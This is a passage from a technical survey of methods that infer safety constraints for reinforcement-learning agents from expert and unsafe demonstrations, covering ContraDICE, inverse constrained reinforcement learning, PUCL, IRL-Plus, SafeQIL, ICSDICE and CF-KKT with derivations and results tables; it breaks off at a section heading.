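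Hoang and colleagues extract the policy by behaviour cloning on the pooled data, weighting each recorded action by $\exp(Q(s,a)/\beta)$. The more common weight is $\exp((Q(s,a)-V(s))/\beta)$. Since $V(s)$ is the same for every action in a state, a sufficiently flexible policy would be the same under either weight. A real network can't fit every state perfectly, and leaving out $V$ gives high-value states more influence on the fit. Hoang and colleagues found the version without $V$ more stable, which they attribute to its reliance on one learned function instead of two.

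### ContraDICE's results

Hoang and colleagues used 18 datasets of simulated running, hand manipulation and kitchen tasks. The learner had one expert trajectory, 10 or 25 bad ones, and an unlabelled set of low-quality data with up to 100 expert trajectories mixed in. Scores run from 0 for random behaviour to 100 for a reference expert.

| Method | Labelled data | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain cloning of the unlabelled data | None | 26.4 |
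| ReCOIL (best earlier method) | Expert | 56.6 |
| ContraDICE with $\alpha = 0$ | Expert | 78.8 |
| SafeDICE | Bad | 19.5 |
| Classifier-weighted cloning, adapted | Expert and bad | 9.2 |
| ContraDICE | Expert and bad | 94.1 |

Bad examples raised the average score by 15 points, but unevenly. On one version of a ball-moving task, the score rose from 34.5 to 92.1, while on a door-opening task it was already near 105 and hardly changed. Adding ten bad trajectories to one expert trajectory was enough to reach the best performance, which otherwise took three to five expert trajectories. Hoang and colleagues estimate from this that two to five bad trajectories are about as useful as one good one.

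These experiments score task reward alone, with no cost or limit, so they do not measure safety. The "bad" trajectories came from random or mediocre policies. The results show that contrasting examples help an agent learn a skill from very little expert data, but not that the agent would avoid the violations of a competent but reckless driver, which resemble expert behaviour much more than random movements do. SafeDICE's low score is also weak evidence about safety, since it had no expert labels and the unlabelled data contained few good trajectories.

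The method also needs tuning. On one running task it scored 8 at $\beta = 10$, 20 at 15 and 94 at 30, although Hoang and colleagues describe performance as consistent over a wide range of $\beta$. On the running tasks, an earlier method that discards poor steps could beat the version without bad examples when there was enough expert data. Hoang and colleagues suggest that weighting the whole pool can still give poor steps too much influence. A 2026 conference paper, *DualCOIL*, has the same objective and a nearly identical abstract, and appears to be ContraDICE under a new name.

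### A policy without a constraint

SafeDICE, UNIQ and ContraDICE share DexDICE's drawback of producing no reusable constraint. Their intermediate quantities resemble costs but also reflect every other difference between the demonstrators. In ContraDICE, for example, $\Psi$ is high on streets along the expert's route and low on streets the expert had no reason to use. If the destination changes, a lawful drive down a new street scores badly, whereas a learned speed limit would still apply there.

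$\Psi$ also depends on the unlabelled data. Adding thousands of motorway drives to that data makes city streets a smaller part of $d_R$. This raises $\Psi$ on every city street for any $\alpha$ below 1, even though the traffic rules have not changed.

The user also loses control over the limit. In a constrained Markov decision process, the user can lower the limit $b$ and retrain with the same cost function. Raising $\alpha$ in ContraDICE pushes the policy harder away from bad data, but no value of $\alpha$ corresponds to a limit such as "at most one red light in a thousand drives". The result is also harder to check. A cost model can score a proposed action at a junction before any car moves, but the policy's action probabilities do not show whether it avoids an action because it is unsafe or because the expert was going somewhere else.

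## Using the learner's own behaviour as the unsafe examples

The methods described so far need someone to record unsafe behaviour. If the reward is known and a simulator is available, the learner can produce the unsafe examples itself by practising there. An expert who passes up an easy chance to earn more reward presumably has a reason, so anything that a reward-seeking learner does and the expert avoids may be unsafe. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL) is based on this idea.

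Anwar and colleagues illustrate this approach with an example of two bridges. The lower bridge is the quicker way to the goal, but there is a lion on it, so the expert takes the upper one. The simulator has no lion, so an agent trained there takes the lower bridge, where the lion would eat the agent in the real world. Comparing the agent's route with the expert's shows that something is wrong with the lower bridge, but doesn't identify the problem.

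### How much an avoided route counts as evidence

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this intuition into a calculation. They assume that the expert is good but imperfect. The probability of a permitted trajectory grows exponentially with its total reward $r(\tau)$, and a forbidden one has probability zero:

$$P(\tau) = \frac{e^{\beta r(\tau)}\,\mathbb{1}_C(\tau)}{Z(C)}.$$

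Here $\mathbb{1}_C(\tau)$ is 1 if the trajectory respects every constraint in the set $C$ and 0 otherwise, and $\beta$ measures how consistently the expert picks high-reward trajectories. $Z(C)$ is the sum of $e^{\beta r(\tau)}$ over all permitted trajectories, and it makes the probabilities add up to 1. The method looks for the constraints that make the demonstrations most probable.

Forbidding a trajectory removes its term from $Z(C)$, so every remaining trajectory becomes more probable. Suppose $\beta = 1$ and there are three routes: the lower bridge with a reward of 10, the upper bridge with 8, and a long forest path with 3. The expert always takes the upper bridge.

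| What is forbidden | Probability of the expert's route |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 11.9% |
| The forest path | 11.9% |
| The lower bridge | 99.3% |
| Both | 100% |

The expert's absence from the forest is almost no evidence that the forest is forbidden, because few people would go that way anyway. Scobee and Sastry saw this effect in a 9-by-9 grid, where their method missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. Hardly any agent heading for the goal would make that move.

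The last row of the table is a problem, though, because forbidding everything the expert did not do always gives the highest likelihood. Scobee and Sastry therefore add one constraint at a time, choosing the one that removes the most probability without ruling out a demonstration, and stop when the fit improves by less than a threshold. With a low threshold or few demonstrations, more of the constraints are false. When 16 volunteers walked around an obstacle on the floor, the method found the obstacle but also marked three clear cells. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) reports the same error in a 6-by-6 grid with 20 trajectories from two kinds of expert. Its method found the forbidden water tiles but also marked several harmless tiles that no expert had visited.

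### The loop and its gradient

Testing every candidate constraint is impossible when states and actions are continuous. Anwar and colleagues replace $\mathbb{1}_C$ with a neural network that gives each state-action pair a feasibility score $\phi_\theta(s,a)$ between 0 and 1. The score of a trajectory, $\phi_\theta(\tau)$, is the product over its steps. Training then repeats a cycle:

1. Train a policy to earn as much reward as possible while keeping the learned cost below a very small budget, with a bonus for randomness.
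2. Run the policy and record its trajectories.
3. Compare them with the expert's, and adjust $\theta$ to raise the cost of the learner's steps and lower the cost of the expert's.
4. Return to step 1 with the new cost.

*Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) has the same structure. An outer classifier separates the learner's states from the expert's, and this classifier constrains an inner policy.

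The update in step 3 comes from the likelihood. With $N$ expert trajectories $\tau_i$, its average logarithm is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N \big[\beta r(\tau_i) + \log\phi_\theta(\tau_i)\big] - \log Z_\theta, \qquad Z_\theta = \sum_\tau e^{\beta r(\tau)}\phi_\theta(\tau).$$

The reward of the demonstrations does not depend on $\theta$, so it drops out of the gradient. For the last term, the identity $\nabla\phi = \phi\,\nabla\log\phi$ gives

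$$\nabla_\theta\log Z_\theta = \sum_\tau \frac{e^{\beta r(\tau)}\phi_\theta(\tau)}{Z_\theta}\,\nabla_\theta\log\phi_\theta(\tau) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\phi_\theta(\tau)\big].$$

The fraction is the probability of $\tau$ under the current constraint, so the sum is an average over the behaviour of the current policy $\pi_\theta$. The full gradient is therefore

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L} = \underset{\text{expert}}{\text{mean}}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\phi_\theta(\tau)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\phi_\theta(\tau)\big].$$

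Taking the cost as $c_\theta = -\log\phi_\theta$, with $C_\theta(\tau)$ as its undiscounted total, reverses the signs:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta C_\theta(\tau)\big] - \underset{\text{expert}}{\text{mean}}\big[\nabla_\theta C_\theta(\tau)\big].$$

This is the gradient of the cost gap, with the learner's trajectories in place of recorded unsafe ones. Unlike a recording, these trajectories change as the cost changes. In the bridge example, the gradient for the lower bridge's cost is simply the share of the learner's trips that cross it, since the expert's share is zero:

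| Cost of the lower bridge | Feasibility score | Share of the learner's trips, and gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 88% |
| 2 | 0.14 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.007 | 5% |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 0.03% |

With a fixed set of unsafe examples, training would keep raising this cost at the same rate indefinitely. When the examples come from the learner's own behaviour, the increase slows as the learner stops using the bridge. Once the learner's behaviour matches the expert's, the two averages cancel and the gradient is zero, even if the learned constraint is wrong.

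The derivation is only approximate in practice, for two reasons. First, the formula for $P(\tau)$ is exact only in deterministic environments, where maximum entropy is among the most studied approaches, according to the survey by Liu and colleagues. Second, the policy in step 1 satisfies a budget on $1-\phi_\theta(\tau)$, which gives the distribution in the formula only if all scores are 0 or 1. With scores in between, the samples come from a somewhat different policy.

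Anwar and colleagues also add a penalty for scores below 1 on both expert and learner trajectories. The penalty favours the smallest constraint that explains the data, which counters the tendency to forbid everything the expert did not do.

### Why the samples must be fresh

Suppose the reward grows with speed, but the expert never exceeds 100 km/h. The first learner has no constraint and drives at 160. Comparing its trajectories with the expert's suggests that 160 is unsafe, but any limit between 100 and 160 would separate the two. If the cost model sets the limit at 130, the next learner drives at just under 130, and the next comparison teaches the cost model to penalise that speed too. Each learner provides unsafe examples where the constraint is still too loose, so the learned limit approaches 100.

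A fixed set of unsafe recordings cannot correct a policy that exploits gaps in what they cover. If all the recorded drivers went at 160, the model has no information about driving at 120, so it cannot correct a policy that drives at that speed.

Training a new policy after every small change to the cost is slow, so Anwar and colleagues use the same trajectories for several updates. If $\bar\theta$ are the parameters from when the policy was last trained, they weight each of the learner's steps by

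$$\omega(s,a) = \frac{\phi_\theta(s,a)}{\phi_{\bar\theta}(s,a)}.$$

This is *importance weighting*. If a step's score has fallen from 0.8 to 0.2 since then, its weight is the ratio 0.25, because an up-to-date policy would take that step less often. The exact weight applies to the whole trajectory and is the product of the ratios for all its steps. That product can be extreme. A hundred steps whose scores each fell by 5% give a weight of 0.006. The per-step version is steadier, but it ignores how a change at one step affects the chance of reaching later ones.

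The weights become unreliable as the old and new policies diverge. Anwar and colleagues estimate an upper bound on the KL divergence between the two policies in each direction, and return to training the policy when either bound passes a limit. Both the weights and this early stopping proved important on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot.

### What the loop learned

In the first experiment, an agent moves around a rectangular track and earns a reward of 3 each time it enters a tile with a dollar sign. The designer wants it to go round the track, but it can earn more by stepping back and forth onto one tile. The learner stopped doing this after comparing its behaviour with that of an expert that went round. In two other tasks, HalfCheetah and a four-legged robot called Ant had to stay out of a region behind the start, although running backwards was easier. The learner reached expert-level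 reward in both.

A variant of adversarial imitation that adds $\log\phi$ to the reward did too. The methods differed when Anwar and colleagues reused Ant's constraint for a simple point robot and for an Ant with two disabled legs. With their constraint, both new agents reached expert level. With the constraints from the imitation variant and from a plain classifier, the agents broke no rules but earned less reward than an agent that ignored the rules, which suggests that those constraints were too restrictive.

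The plain classifier had also done much worse on HalfCheetah, but this had little to do with the constraint it learned. Peng and Billard (2024), in *Learning Constraint Network from Demonstrations via Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Memory Replay*, reran the original code and found that the two methods' learned constraints were about equally accurate. A classifier gives a score of 0.5 to steps that the expert and the learner share, so even expert-like behaviour accumulates cost. Because the budget was zero, the multiplier on the cost grew throughout training and drove down the reward. When Peng and Billard counted only scores below 0.2 as violations, the classifier eventually earned as much reward as the original method. A policy's performance is therefore an unreliable measure of the learned constraint, and Peng and Billard recommend also measuring how well the learned forbidden region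 overlaps with the true one.

### Safe steps that count as unsafe

Most of what a reward-seeking learner does is harmless. To reach the lower bridge it crosses a meadow that the expert never visits, and the gradient raises the cost of the meadow as well as the bridge. This makes no difference on the original task, because the agent avoids both. But if the next goal lies in the meadow, the agent will not go there. The training loop doesn't correct the error, because once the learner avoids the meadow, neither the expert nor the learner produces any data about it.

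A different problem arises where the learner and the expert overlap. On steps they share, the learner's average pushes the cost up and the expert's pushes it down. These effects cancel on average, but small samples leave noise. Meanwhile, the learner no longer visits the forbidden regions it discovered earlier, so their cost can fall as shared parameters change. Peng and Billard call this *constraint forgetting*. In one of their tests of Anwar and colleagues' method, a robot had to pass an irregular obstacle. By iteration 18, the model correctly classified most of the forbidden area. By iteration 26, the policy was close to the demonstrations and the model again classified part of that area as permitted. By iteration 30, the robot was drifting into it.

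One way to handle the mislabelling is positive-unlabelled learning, which here labels the expert's steps "safe" and leaves the learner's steps unlabelled. Peng and Billard first tried the simplest version, which trains a classifier to separate the expert's steps from the learner's but forbids a step only if its score is below a threshold lower than 0.5. With a threshold of 0.2 and equal weight on the two sets, a step is forbidden only if the learner takes it at least four times as often as the expert.

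The justification for shifting the threshold assumes that the expert and the learner behave alike wherever behaviour is safe. This assumption fails in the meadow, where it is safe to go but only the learner goes. Peng and Billard also store the most suspicious steps from each iteration and reuse them later, which reduces forgetting. They compared their method with Anwar and colleagues' on three tasks, with five runs each. Theirs recovered the constraint more accurately when a robot had to stay between two walls or go round an irregular obstacle. The two methods differed little on the third task, which had a single wall.

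### Positive-unlabelled constraint learning

Peng and Billard (2024), in *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, drop the assumption of similar behaviour. Their method, PUCL, picks out the learner's steps that are most likely to be unsafe and ignores the rest. Each iteration has five parts:

1. Train the policy under the current constraint and run it from the starting points of the demonstrations.
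2. Keep only trajectories that earn more than the matching demonstration, by a margin that allows for an imperfect expert. A learner that earns less gives no reason to suspect a violation.
3. Measure the distance from each remaining step to the nearest one to three expert steps. Mark the step as reliably unsafe if this distance exceeds a threshold $d_r$.
4. Add one more step from each trajectory, the one closest to those already marked, in case the true boundary runs nearer to the demonstrations.
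5. Train a classifier to separate the expert's steps from the marked ones, including those marked in earlier iterations.

Most steps near the demonstrations are left out of the unsafe class, so the two classes no longer contradict each other. The stored steps again prevent forgetting.

Peng and Billard tested PUCL on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a target around obstacles of unknown shape. With 4 demonstrations in two dimensions and 10 in three, almost none of the final policy's steps broke the true constraint. Anwar and colleagues' method learned a less accurate unsafe region that included some states from the demonstrations.

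In a third task, the arm had to infer from 30 demonstrations that a user wanted it to move more slowly than its motors allowed. Averaged over eight runs, 3.5% of the steps under PUCL were too fast, against 28.1% for the older method. The overlap between the learned and true forbidden regions, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.87 for PUCL and 0.77 for the older method. The older method's violation rate varied much more between runs, with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points. On HalfCheetah, PUCL had the best overlap but the second-lowest violation rate.

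PUCL still forbids too much. In a separate set of 15 runs on the three-dimensional task, the learned constraint covered 94% of the truly forbidden region, but only 48% of the region it forbade was truly forbidden. Only 0.5% of the policy's steps were violations. The constraint is too broad because, under the distance rule, a meadow far from every demonstration looks as unsafe as the bridge. PUCL therefore mainly corrects errors close to the expert's path.

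The result also depends strongly on $d_r$, as Peng and Billard acknowledge. At $d_r = 0$, nearly everything outside the demonstrations counts as unsafe, while a large value misses real hazards. For the arm's position, $d_r$ has a physical meaning, roughly how far the expert stays from obstacles. Distance has no such meaning in HalfCheetah, whose 18 state variables mix positions, angles and speeds. Peng and Billard set $d_r$ by guessing that about 80% of an unconstrained learner's steps were unsafe, but nobody may be able to make that guess for a new task.

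### Treating the cost as part of the reward

The loop is also awkward to train because it solves three problems at once. It adjusts the policy, the cost, and the multiplier $\lambda$ that keeps the policy within its budget. Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth, in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the multiplier is unnecessary. A fixed cost needs a multiplier to make violations unattractive enough, but a learned cost can simply grow. If $\lambda c$ is an allowed cost whenever $c$ is, the problem reduces to

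$$\max_c\,\min_\pi\; J(\pi_E,\, r-c) - J(\pi,\, r-c),$$

where $J(\pi, f)$ is the expected total of $f$ under policy $\pi$, and $\pi_E$ is the expert. For a given policy, the only part that depends on $c$ is the learner's expected cost minus the expert's, so step 3 of the loop keeps its gradient. In step 1, the learner just maximises $r - c$. This is ordinary inverse reinforcement learning with part of the reward already known.

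The likelihood model gives a similar result. Since $\phi_\theta(\tau) = e^{-C_\theta(\tau)}$, the product $e^{\beta r(\tau)}\phi_\theta(\tau)$ equals $e^{\beta r(\tau) - C_\theta(\tau)}$, in which the cost is already a penalty.

The reduction does not apply to a cost between 0 and 1, since it cannot grow. Hugessen and colleagues' basic version clips the network's output between 0 and 20 and rescales the reward. Their fuller version, IRL-Plus, removes the upper limit and penalises the squared cost of expert steps, which should be zero. It also estimates future reward and future cost with separate networks, and periodically resets the last layer of the cost estimator so that it can adapt to the changing cost.

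Hugessen and colleagues compared both versions with Anwar and colleagues' method on five simulated robots, mostly with limits on position. They ran each method five times per robot, for five million steps each time. They measured the reward earned before the first violation and the share of episodes with any violation, and summarised each measure with four statistics.

| | Reward before the first violation | Episodes with a violation |
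|---|---|---|
| Basic version | Usually higher, not always significantly | Significantly fewer on 3 of 4 statistics |
| IRL-Plus | Significantly higher on 4 of 4 | Significantly fewer on 3 of 4 |

Overall, most of IRL-Plus's advantage over the basic version came from the penalty on expert costs. In three of the five individual tasks, however, at least one of the simpler versions earned significantly more reward than IRL-Plus with a similar violation rate. In the other two, the confidence intervals overlapped on both measures. When 20%, 50% or 80% of HalfCheetah's "expert" trajectories contained violations, IRL-Plus and the older method both kept violations near zero. IRL-Plus earned more reward, but the difference was significant only at 20%.

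The comparison also changes two things at once. IRL-Plus drops the older method's extra multiplier, and it trains its policy with a different reinforcement learning algorithm, soft actor-critic (SAC). Hugessen and colleagues tried to rebuild the older method with SAC, but none of six settings worked consistently, so they do not conclude that the simpler approach is always better. Still, IRL-Plus matched the older method with almost no tuning, so there is little evidence that the multiplier helps during learning.

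A learned cost may not transfer to a new task, because a cost that is just large enough to outweigh the reward in one task may be too small in another. Penalties in general have this weakness. Hugessen and colleagues propose reusing the learned cost as a constraint and finding a new multiplier for each new task, but their experiments do not test this.

### SafeQIL

Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, go further and recover no separate constraint. Their objection to multiplying scores along a trajectory is that one unfamiliar step can condemn the whole trajectory, which gives the agent no credit for returning to safety. In their method, SafeQIL, a classifier estimates the probability $p(s)$ that a state comes from the demonstrations. The agent then learns the long-term value, $Q(s,a)$, of a blended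 reward:

$$R = p(s)\,r(s,a) + \big(1-p(s)\big)\log p(s).$$

$-\log p(s)$ is a penalty for unfamiliar states. With a task reward of 1, a step in a familiar state with $p = 0.9$ is worth 0.89, and a step in an unfamiliar state with $p = 0.1$ is worth −1.97. An action that leads back to familiar states gains value from the rewards that follow. SafeQIL also penalises the value of an unfamiliar step when it exceeds an estimate from a matching demonstrated step, so that a high task reward does not lead the agent into unfamiliar states.

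Papadopoulos and Vouros recorded 40 demonstrations per task from people steering simulated robots with a keyboard. The table gives the average cost per episode over three runs, with the reward in brackets. For Anwar and colleagues' method, it shows results from the safer of two settings. The variational method, from the benchmark by Liu, Luo and colleagues, learns a distribution over possible constraints.

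| Task | SafeQIL | Anwar and colleagues | Variational method | Adversarial imitation | No constraint (SAC) | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point-Goal1 | 34 (5.3) | 43 (−0.5) | 63 (21.9) | 45 (7.2) | 49 (27.5) | 0 (11.4) |
| Point-Circle2 | 29 (27.1) | 34 (8.2) | 5 (26.3) | 34 (11.9) | 392 (58.8) | 0 (24.3) |
| Car-Button1 | 70 (−3.8) | 146 (−15.8) | 35 (−14.1) | 98 (0.1) | 299 (19.5) | 0 (14.1) |
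| Car-Push2 | 57 (−0.6) | 179 (1.2) | 56 (−9.1) | 88 (0.8) | 245 (1.5) | 0 (7.5) |

SafeQIL had a lower cost than Anwar and colleagues' method on every task. But the human demonstrators broke no rules, and only the variational method came close to that, on Point-Circle2. On the two car tasks, SafeQIL's reward was negative, so part of its safety came from failing to do the task. The results also varied widely. On Car-Button1, SafeQIL's cost had a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 73.

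Removing the penalty on excess values lowered the average cost on Point-Goal1 from 34 to 29, but raised its standard deviation from 3 to 14. The penalty seems to make training more consistent but not safer on average. The table is better evidence that human demonstrations are hard to learn from than that a separate constraint is unnecessary.

### Violations during training

All these methods reveal where the learned constraint is too loose by letting the learner violate the true one. The first policy has no useful constraint, and each later policy exploits whatever the current cost fails to penalise. Zhang and colleagues identify these violations as a central drawback of ICRL.

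Unsafe examples generated in a simulator hurt nobody. The simulator has no lion, so the agent can cross the lower bridge as often as training requires. But the simulator must resemble reality in other respects. If it lets a car take corners faster than real tyres can grip, the expert will seem to be driving slower than it could, and the learner will mistake a limit of physics for a rule. Anwar and colleagues add that for some systems, such as industrial plants, even a simulator without the constraints is difficult to build.

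Without a simulator, the learner would have to practise on the real system. One of Hugessen and colleagues' runs took five million steps, which at ten decisions a second would be almost six days of continuous driving. At the start, the policy would not yet have learned to stop at red lights.

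## Constructing unsafe examples from fixed data

A learner that cannot interact with the environment can still identify higher-reward behaviour that the expert avoided. The reasoning is the same as in the online loop. The expert earns the highest reward possible within the constraints, so any trajectory that earns more from the same starting state must violate a constraint somewhere.

This argument holds only if the expert earns the highest reward possible within the rules, the learner scores trajectories with the same reward the expert maximises, and the higher-reward trajectory is physically possible. Even then, it shows only that the trajectory broke a rule somewhere, not at which step.

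### Sampling trajectories that beat the expert

In *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, Chou, Berenson and Ozay turned this argument into an algorithm. It is given the laws of motion, the limits on steering and acceleration, the start and goal of each task, and a way to score trajectories, for instance by length. Only the forbidden region is unknown. For each demonstration, the algorithm samples trajectories that obey these laws and limits, have the same start and goal, and score better than the expert's, and it treats all of them as unsafe.

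It finds these trajectories by *hit-and-run sampling*. Starting from one better-scoring trajectory, it picks a random direction in the space of all trajectories, moves a random distance that way without leaving the better-scoring set, and repeats. With enough repetitions, the samples spread evenly over the set.

To locate the forbidden region, the algorithm divides space into cells and looks for a map that marks each cell as safe or unsafe. Every cell that a demonstration visits must be safe, and every better-scoring trajectory must pass through at least one unsafe cell. A cell is certainly unsafe if no map that marks it safe can meet both requirements.

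Chou and colleagues measured how much the unsafe trajectories add on a 5-by-5 grid with a U-shaped forbidden region. Such a grid has $2^{25}$ possible maps, or about 34 million. It is small enough that they could list every shorter path instead of sampling. The table shows how many maps remained consistent with the data:

| Demonstrations | Safe trajectories only | Safe and unsafe trajectories |
|---|---|---|
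| 1 | 262,144 | 11,648 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 48 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 12 |
| 4 | 256 | 3 |

Safe trajectories can only show that cells are safe. After four demonstrations, eight cells are still undecided, so $2^8 = 256$ maps remain possible. Adding the shorter paths as unsafe examples reduces these to three maps, which differ only in two cells. At least one of these cells is forbidden, but no shorter path passes through only one of them, so the data do not determine which.

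A long unsafe trajectory is weak evidence about which points are unsafe. If a ten-step trajectory starts and ends at safe points, the violation could be at any of the eight steps between. Knowing that the trajectory is unsafe rules out only one of the 256 ways to label those steps safe or unsafe, the one in which all eight are safe. Chou and colleagues therefore also alter short stretches of a demonstration and keep the rest fixed. If replacing a single point improves the score, the new point must be unsafe. This works when the score is a sum over the steps, because otherwise a better stretch could make the whole trajectory worse.

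### When a premise fails

Real experts are rarely optimal. If a driver takes a slower road out of habit, the faster road looks forbidden. One remedy is to label a route unsafe only if it beats the driver's time by more than some margin. Suppose the driver took 22 minutes and is at most 10% slower than the best lawful route. The best lawful route then takes at least 20 minutes, so only routes under 20 minutes count as unsafe. A wide margin avoids labeling safe routes as unsafe but discards most of the evidence.

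Chou and colleagues tested a graded margin on demonstrations from people steering a simulated car around an obstacle, where a lower score was better. They treated a trajectory as certainly unsafe if its score was below 90% of the human's, and decreased the probability linearly to zero between 90% and 100%. The learned map had a larger error than in any of their other experiments, which they had expected because some of these labels are wrong.

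A margin does not help much if the reward is wrong. Suppose the learner's reward counts only travel time, but the driver also avoids bumpy roads. The learner then treats every quick but bumpy road as forbidden, however much time it would save, and more demonstrations from the same driver do not correct the mistake.

Wrong dynamics produce trajectories that nobody could drive, so the learner wrongly treats a physical limit as a rule, as it would in an unrealistic simulator. Xu and Liu (2024), in *Robust Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Misspecification*, propose a constraint inference method that allows for a mismatch between the learner's dynamics and the real ones. The 2018 algorithm avoids the problem because its learner has the exact dynamics. A learner with only recordings must either find the better behaviour among them or learn the dynamics from them.

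### Reweighting recorded behaviour

Quan and colleagues search the recordings. Their method is called Inverse Constrained Superior Distribution Correction Estimation (ICSDICE), and it belongs to the same family of reweighting methods as SafeDICE. It starts from a fixed dataset that contains expert trajectories and others that may break the rules, with a reward recorded at every step. The survey by Liu and colleagues, which shares an author with ICSDICE, gives the objective as

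$$\max_{d}\; \mathbb{E}_{d}[r(s,a)] - \beta\, D_f(d\,\|\,d_O) \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(s,a)\,c(s,a) \le 0 \;\text{ for every pair.}$$

Here $d_O$ is the occupancy distribution of the whole dataset, and $d$ must be one that some policy could produce. $D_f$ belongs to a family of divergences that includes the KL divergence, and $\beta$ sets how strongly it keeps $d$ close to the recorded behaviour. The constraint forbids any visit to a pair with a positive cost.

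A distribution over state-action pairs is *superior* if some policy could produce it and its average reward is higher than the expert's. Since the expert gets the highest average reward possible within the constraints, every superior distribution must include at least one forbidden pair. A suitable cost function is therefore positive on at least one pair in each superior distribution and zero on every pair that the expert visits.

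This step needs a hard constraint. Under a soft limit, an expert might run one red light in ten drives, while a superior driver might run two. The superior driver then exceeds the limit without visiting any state-action pair that the expert avoids.

A small example shows the reweighting. Suppose expert drives earn 8 and the dataset also contains fast drives through red lights, which earn 10, and slow drives, which earn 3. If each drive counts as a single item and the divergence is KL, the best distribution multiplies each recorded share by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to 1:

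| | Expert drives (8) | Red-light drives (10) | Slow drives (3) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded shares | 60% | 20% | 20% | 7.4 |
| Reweighted, $\beta = 10$ | 62% | 25% | 13% | 7.9 |
| Reweighted, $\beta = 1$ | 29% | 71% | 0.06% | 9.4 |

With $\beta = 10$, the result stays so close to the data that it gets less reward than the expert and is uninformative. Lowering $\beta$ to 1 gives a result that gets more reward than the expert and differs from the expert in running red lights.

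Red-light drives also differ from expert drives in harmless ways, such as the streets they use. Penalising all of these differences would also explain the expert's behaviour, but it would block many other tasks. Quan and colleagues therefore favour sparse costs, which penalise few pairs. As with the cost gap, a sparse cost can still penalise a harmless difference that arose by chance.

Quan and colleagues also apply discounting to both the learned and the observed distributions. A raw count weights all recorded steps equally, while a discounted occupancy distribution gives early steps more weight. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the first 100 steps of a 1,000-step trajectory make up 10% of the recording but 63% of the discounted occupancy. Comparing a discounted distribution with a raw one could therefore assign a cost to steps just because they come early.

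The dataset must already contain violations. Reweighting can join parts of different trajectories, but it cannot add an unrecorded state-action pair. If every recorded pair is permitted, any policy confined to those pairs obeys the rules and cannot outperform an optimal expert, so no superior distribution exists. Liu and colleagues describe a generator that recombines recorded pairs into new trajectories, but it also cannot produce kinds of violation that are missing from the data.

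Work on related methods, rather than tests of ICSDICE itself, suggests two further difficulties. *Revisiting Distribution Correction Estimation for Offline Imitation Learning with Suboptimal Dataset* argues that imitation methods in this family either assume strict data coverage or add a penalty that limits performance. *Semi-gradient DICE for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that a common training shortcut yields corrections to a policy's action probabilities, not to its occupancy distribution. Average rewards calculated from these corrections can be wrong, and ICSDICE's argument depends on comparing average rewards.

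Quan and colleagues report that ICSDICE recovered constraints more accurately than the methods they compared it with and also worked on tasks with many state variables. It performed less well in later experiments by Zhang and colleagues, who were testing a rival method.

### Imagining violations with a learned model

That rival method is called Counterfactual KKT (CF-KKT), and Chou is one of its three authors. Its cost model learns from expert trajectories alone. Where the 2018 algorithm needed the exact laws of motion, CF-KKT learns an approximation of them and uses it to imagine what would have happened if the expert had acted differently:

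1. Train a neural network $\hat f$ on the expert's recorded steps to predict the next state from the present state and action.
2. Take 24 consecutive expert steps and add random noise to each action, keeping it within the machine's limits. Make 64 altered sequences in this way.
3. Use $\hat f$ to predict where each altered sequence leads. Also run the expert's original actions through $\hat f$ from the same state.
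4. Add up the discounted reward over the 24 steps, plus an estimate of the reward still to come from the last state.
5. Keep an altered sequence if its total is higher than that of the original actions.

Running the original actions through the model as well isolates the effect of the change in actions, and some of the model's errors cancel. The difference between the two totals is the *value-augmented advantage*,

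$$\hat A = \hat J(u) - \hat J(u^E), \qquad \hat J(u) = \gamma^{H}\,\hat V(x_H) + \sum_{t<H}\gamma^{t}\,r(x_t,u_t),$$

where $u$ stands for the altered actions, $u^E$ for the expert's original ones, and $x_t$ for the states that $\hat f$ predicts under the actions in question. The number of steps $H$ is 24. Zhang and colleagues train $\hat V$ to predict how much reward the expert went on to earn from each recorded state. Without it, a car that speeds up for 24 steps and ends up facing a wall could count as an improvement.

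### The lemma and its proof

Zhang and colleagues prove that a positive advantage implies a violation in an idealised case where the expert is globally optimal, the dynamics are exact, and $\hat V$ is replaced by $V^\star(x)$, the highest reward that can still be earned from $x$ within the rules in the remaining time. If no permitted continuation exists, $V^\star(x) = -\infty$. Let $J(u)$ be the total for the actions $u$, and let $u^E$ be the expert's actions. If $J(u) > J(u^E)$, then at least one of the $H$ altered steps is forbidden.

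The proof is by contradiction. Suppose all $H$ steps are permitted. If no permitted continuation exists from the last state, $J(u) = -\infty$, which cannot exceed the expert's total. Otherwise, joining the $H$ steps to the best permitted continuation gives a trajectory that obeys the rules throughout, starts from the expert's state and earns $J(u)$. But the expert is optimal from that state, so $J(u) \le J(u^E)$, which contradicts the assumption that $J(u) > J(u^E)$.

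In practice, $\hat V$ never returns $-\infty$, which can cause false alarms. Suppose an altered sequence has the car approaching a junction too fast to stop, with the red light still 30 steps away. The lemma would exclude this sequence because no lawful continuation exists. But $\hat V$ is estimated only from drives in which the expert could stop, so it may give the last state a high value, and CF-KKT then labels 24 lawful steps as unsafe. The learned constraint would start too early, at or even before the point where the violation becomes unavoidable.

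Global optimality is also a strong requirement, because an expert may have found the best version of one route while a different lawful route is better. Zhang and colleagues do not expect the lemma's assumptions to hold exactly, and they use a positive advantage as a rule of thumb.

### Training on the imagined violations

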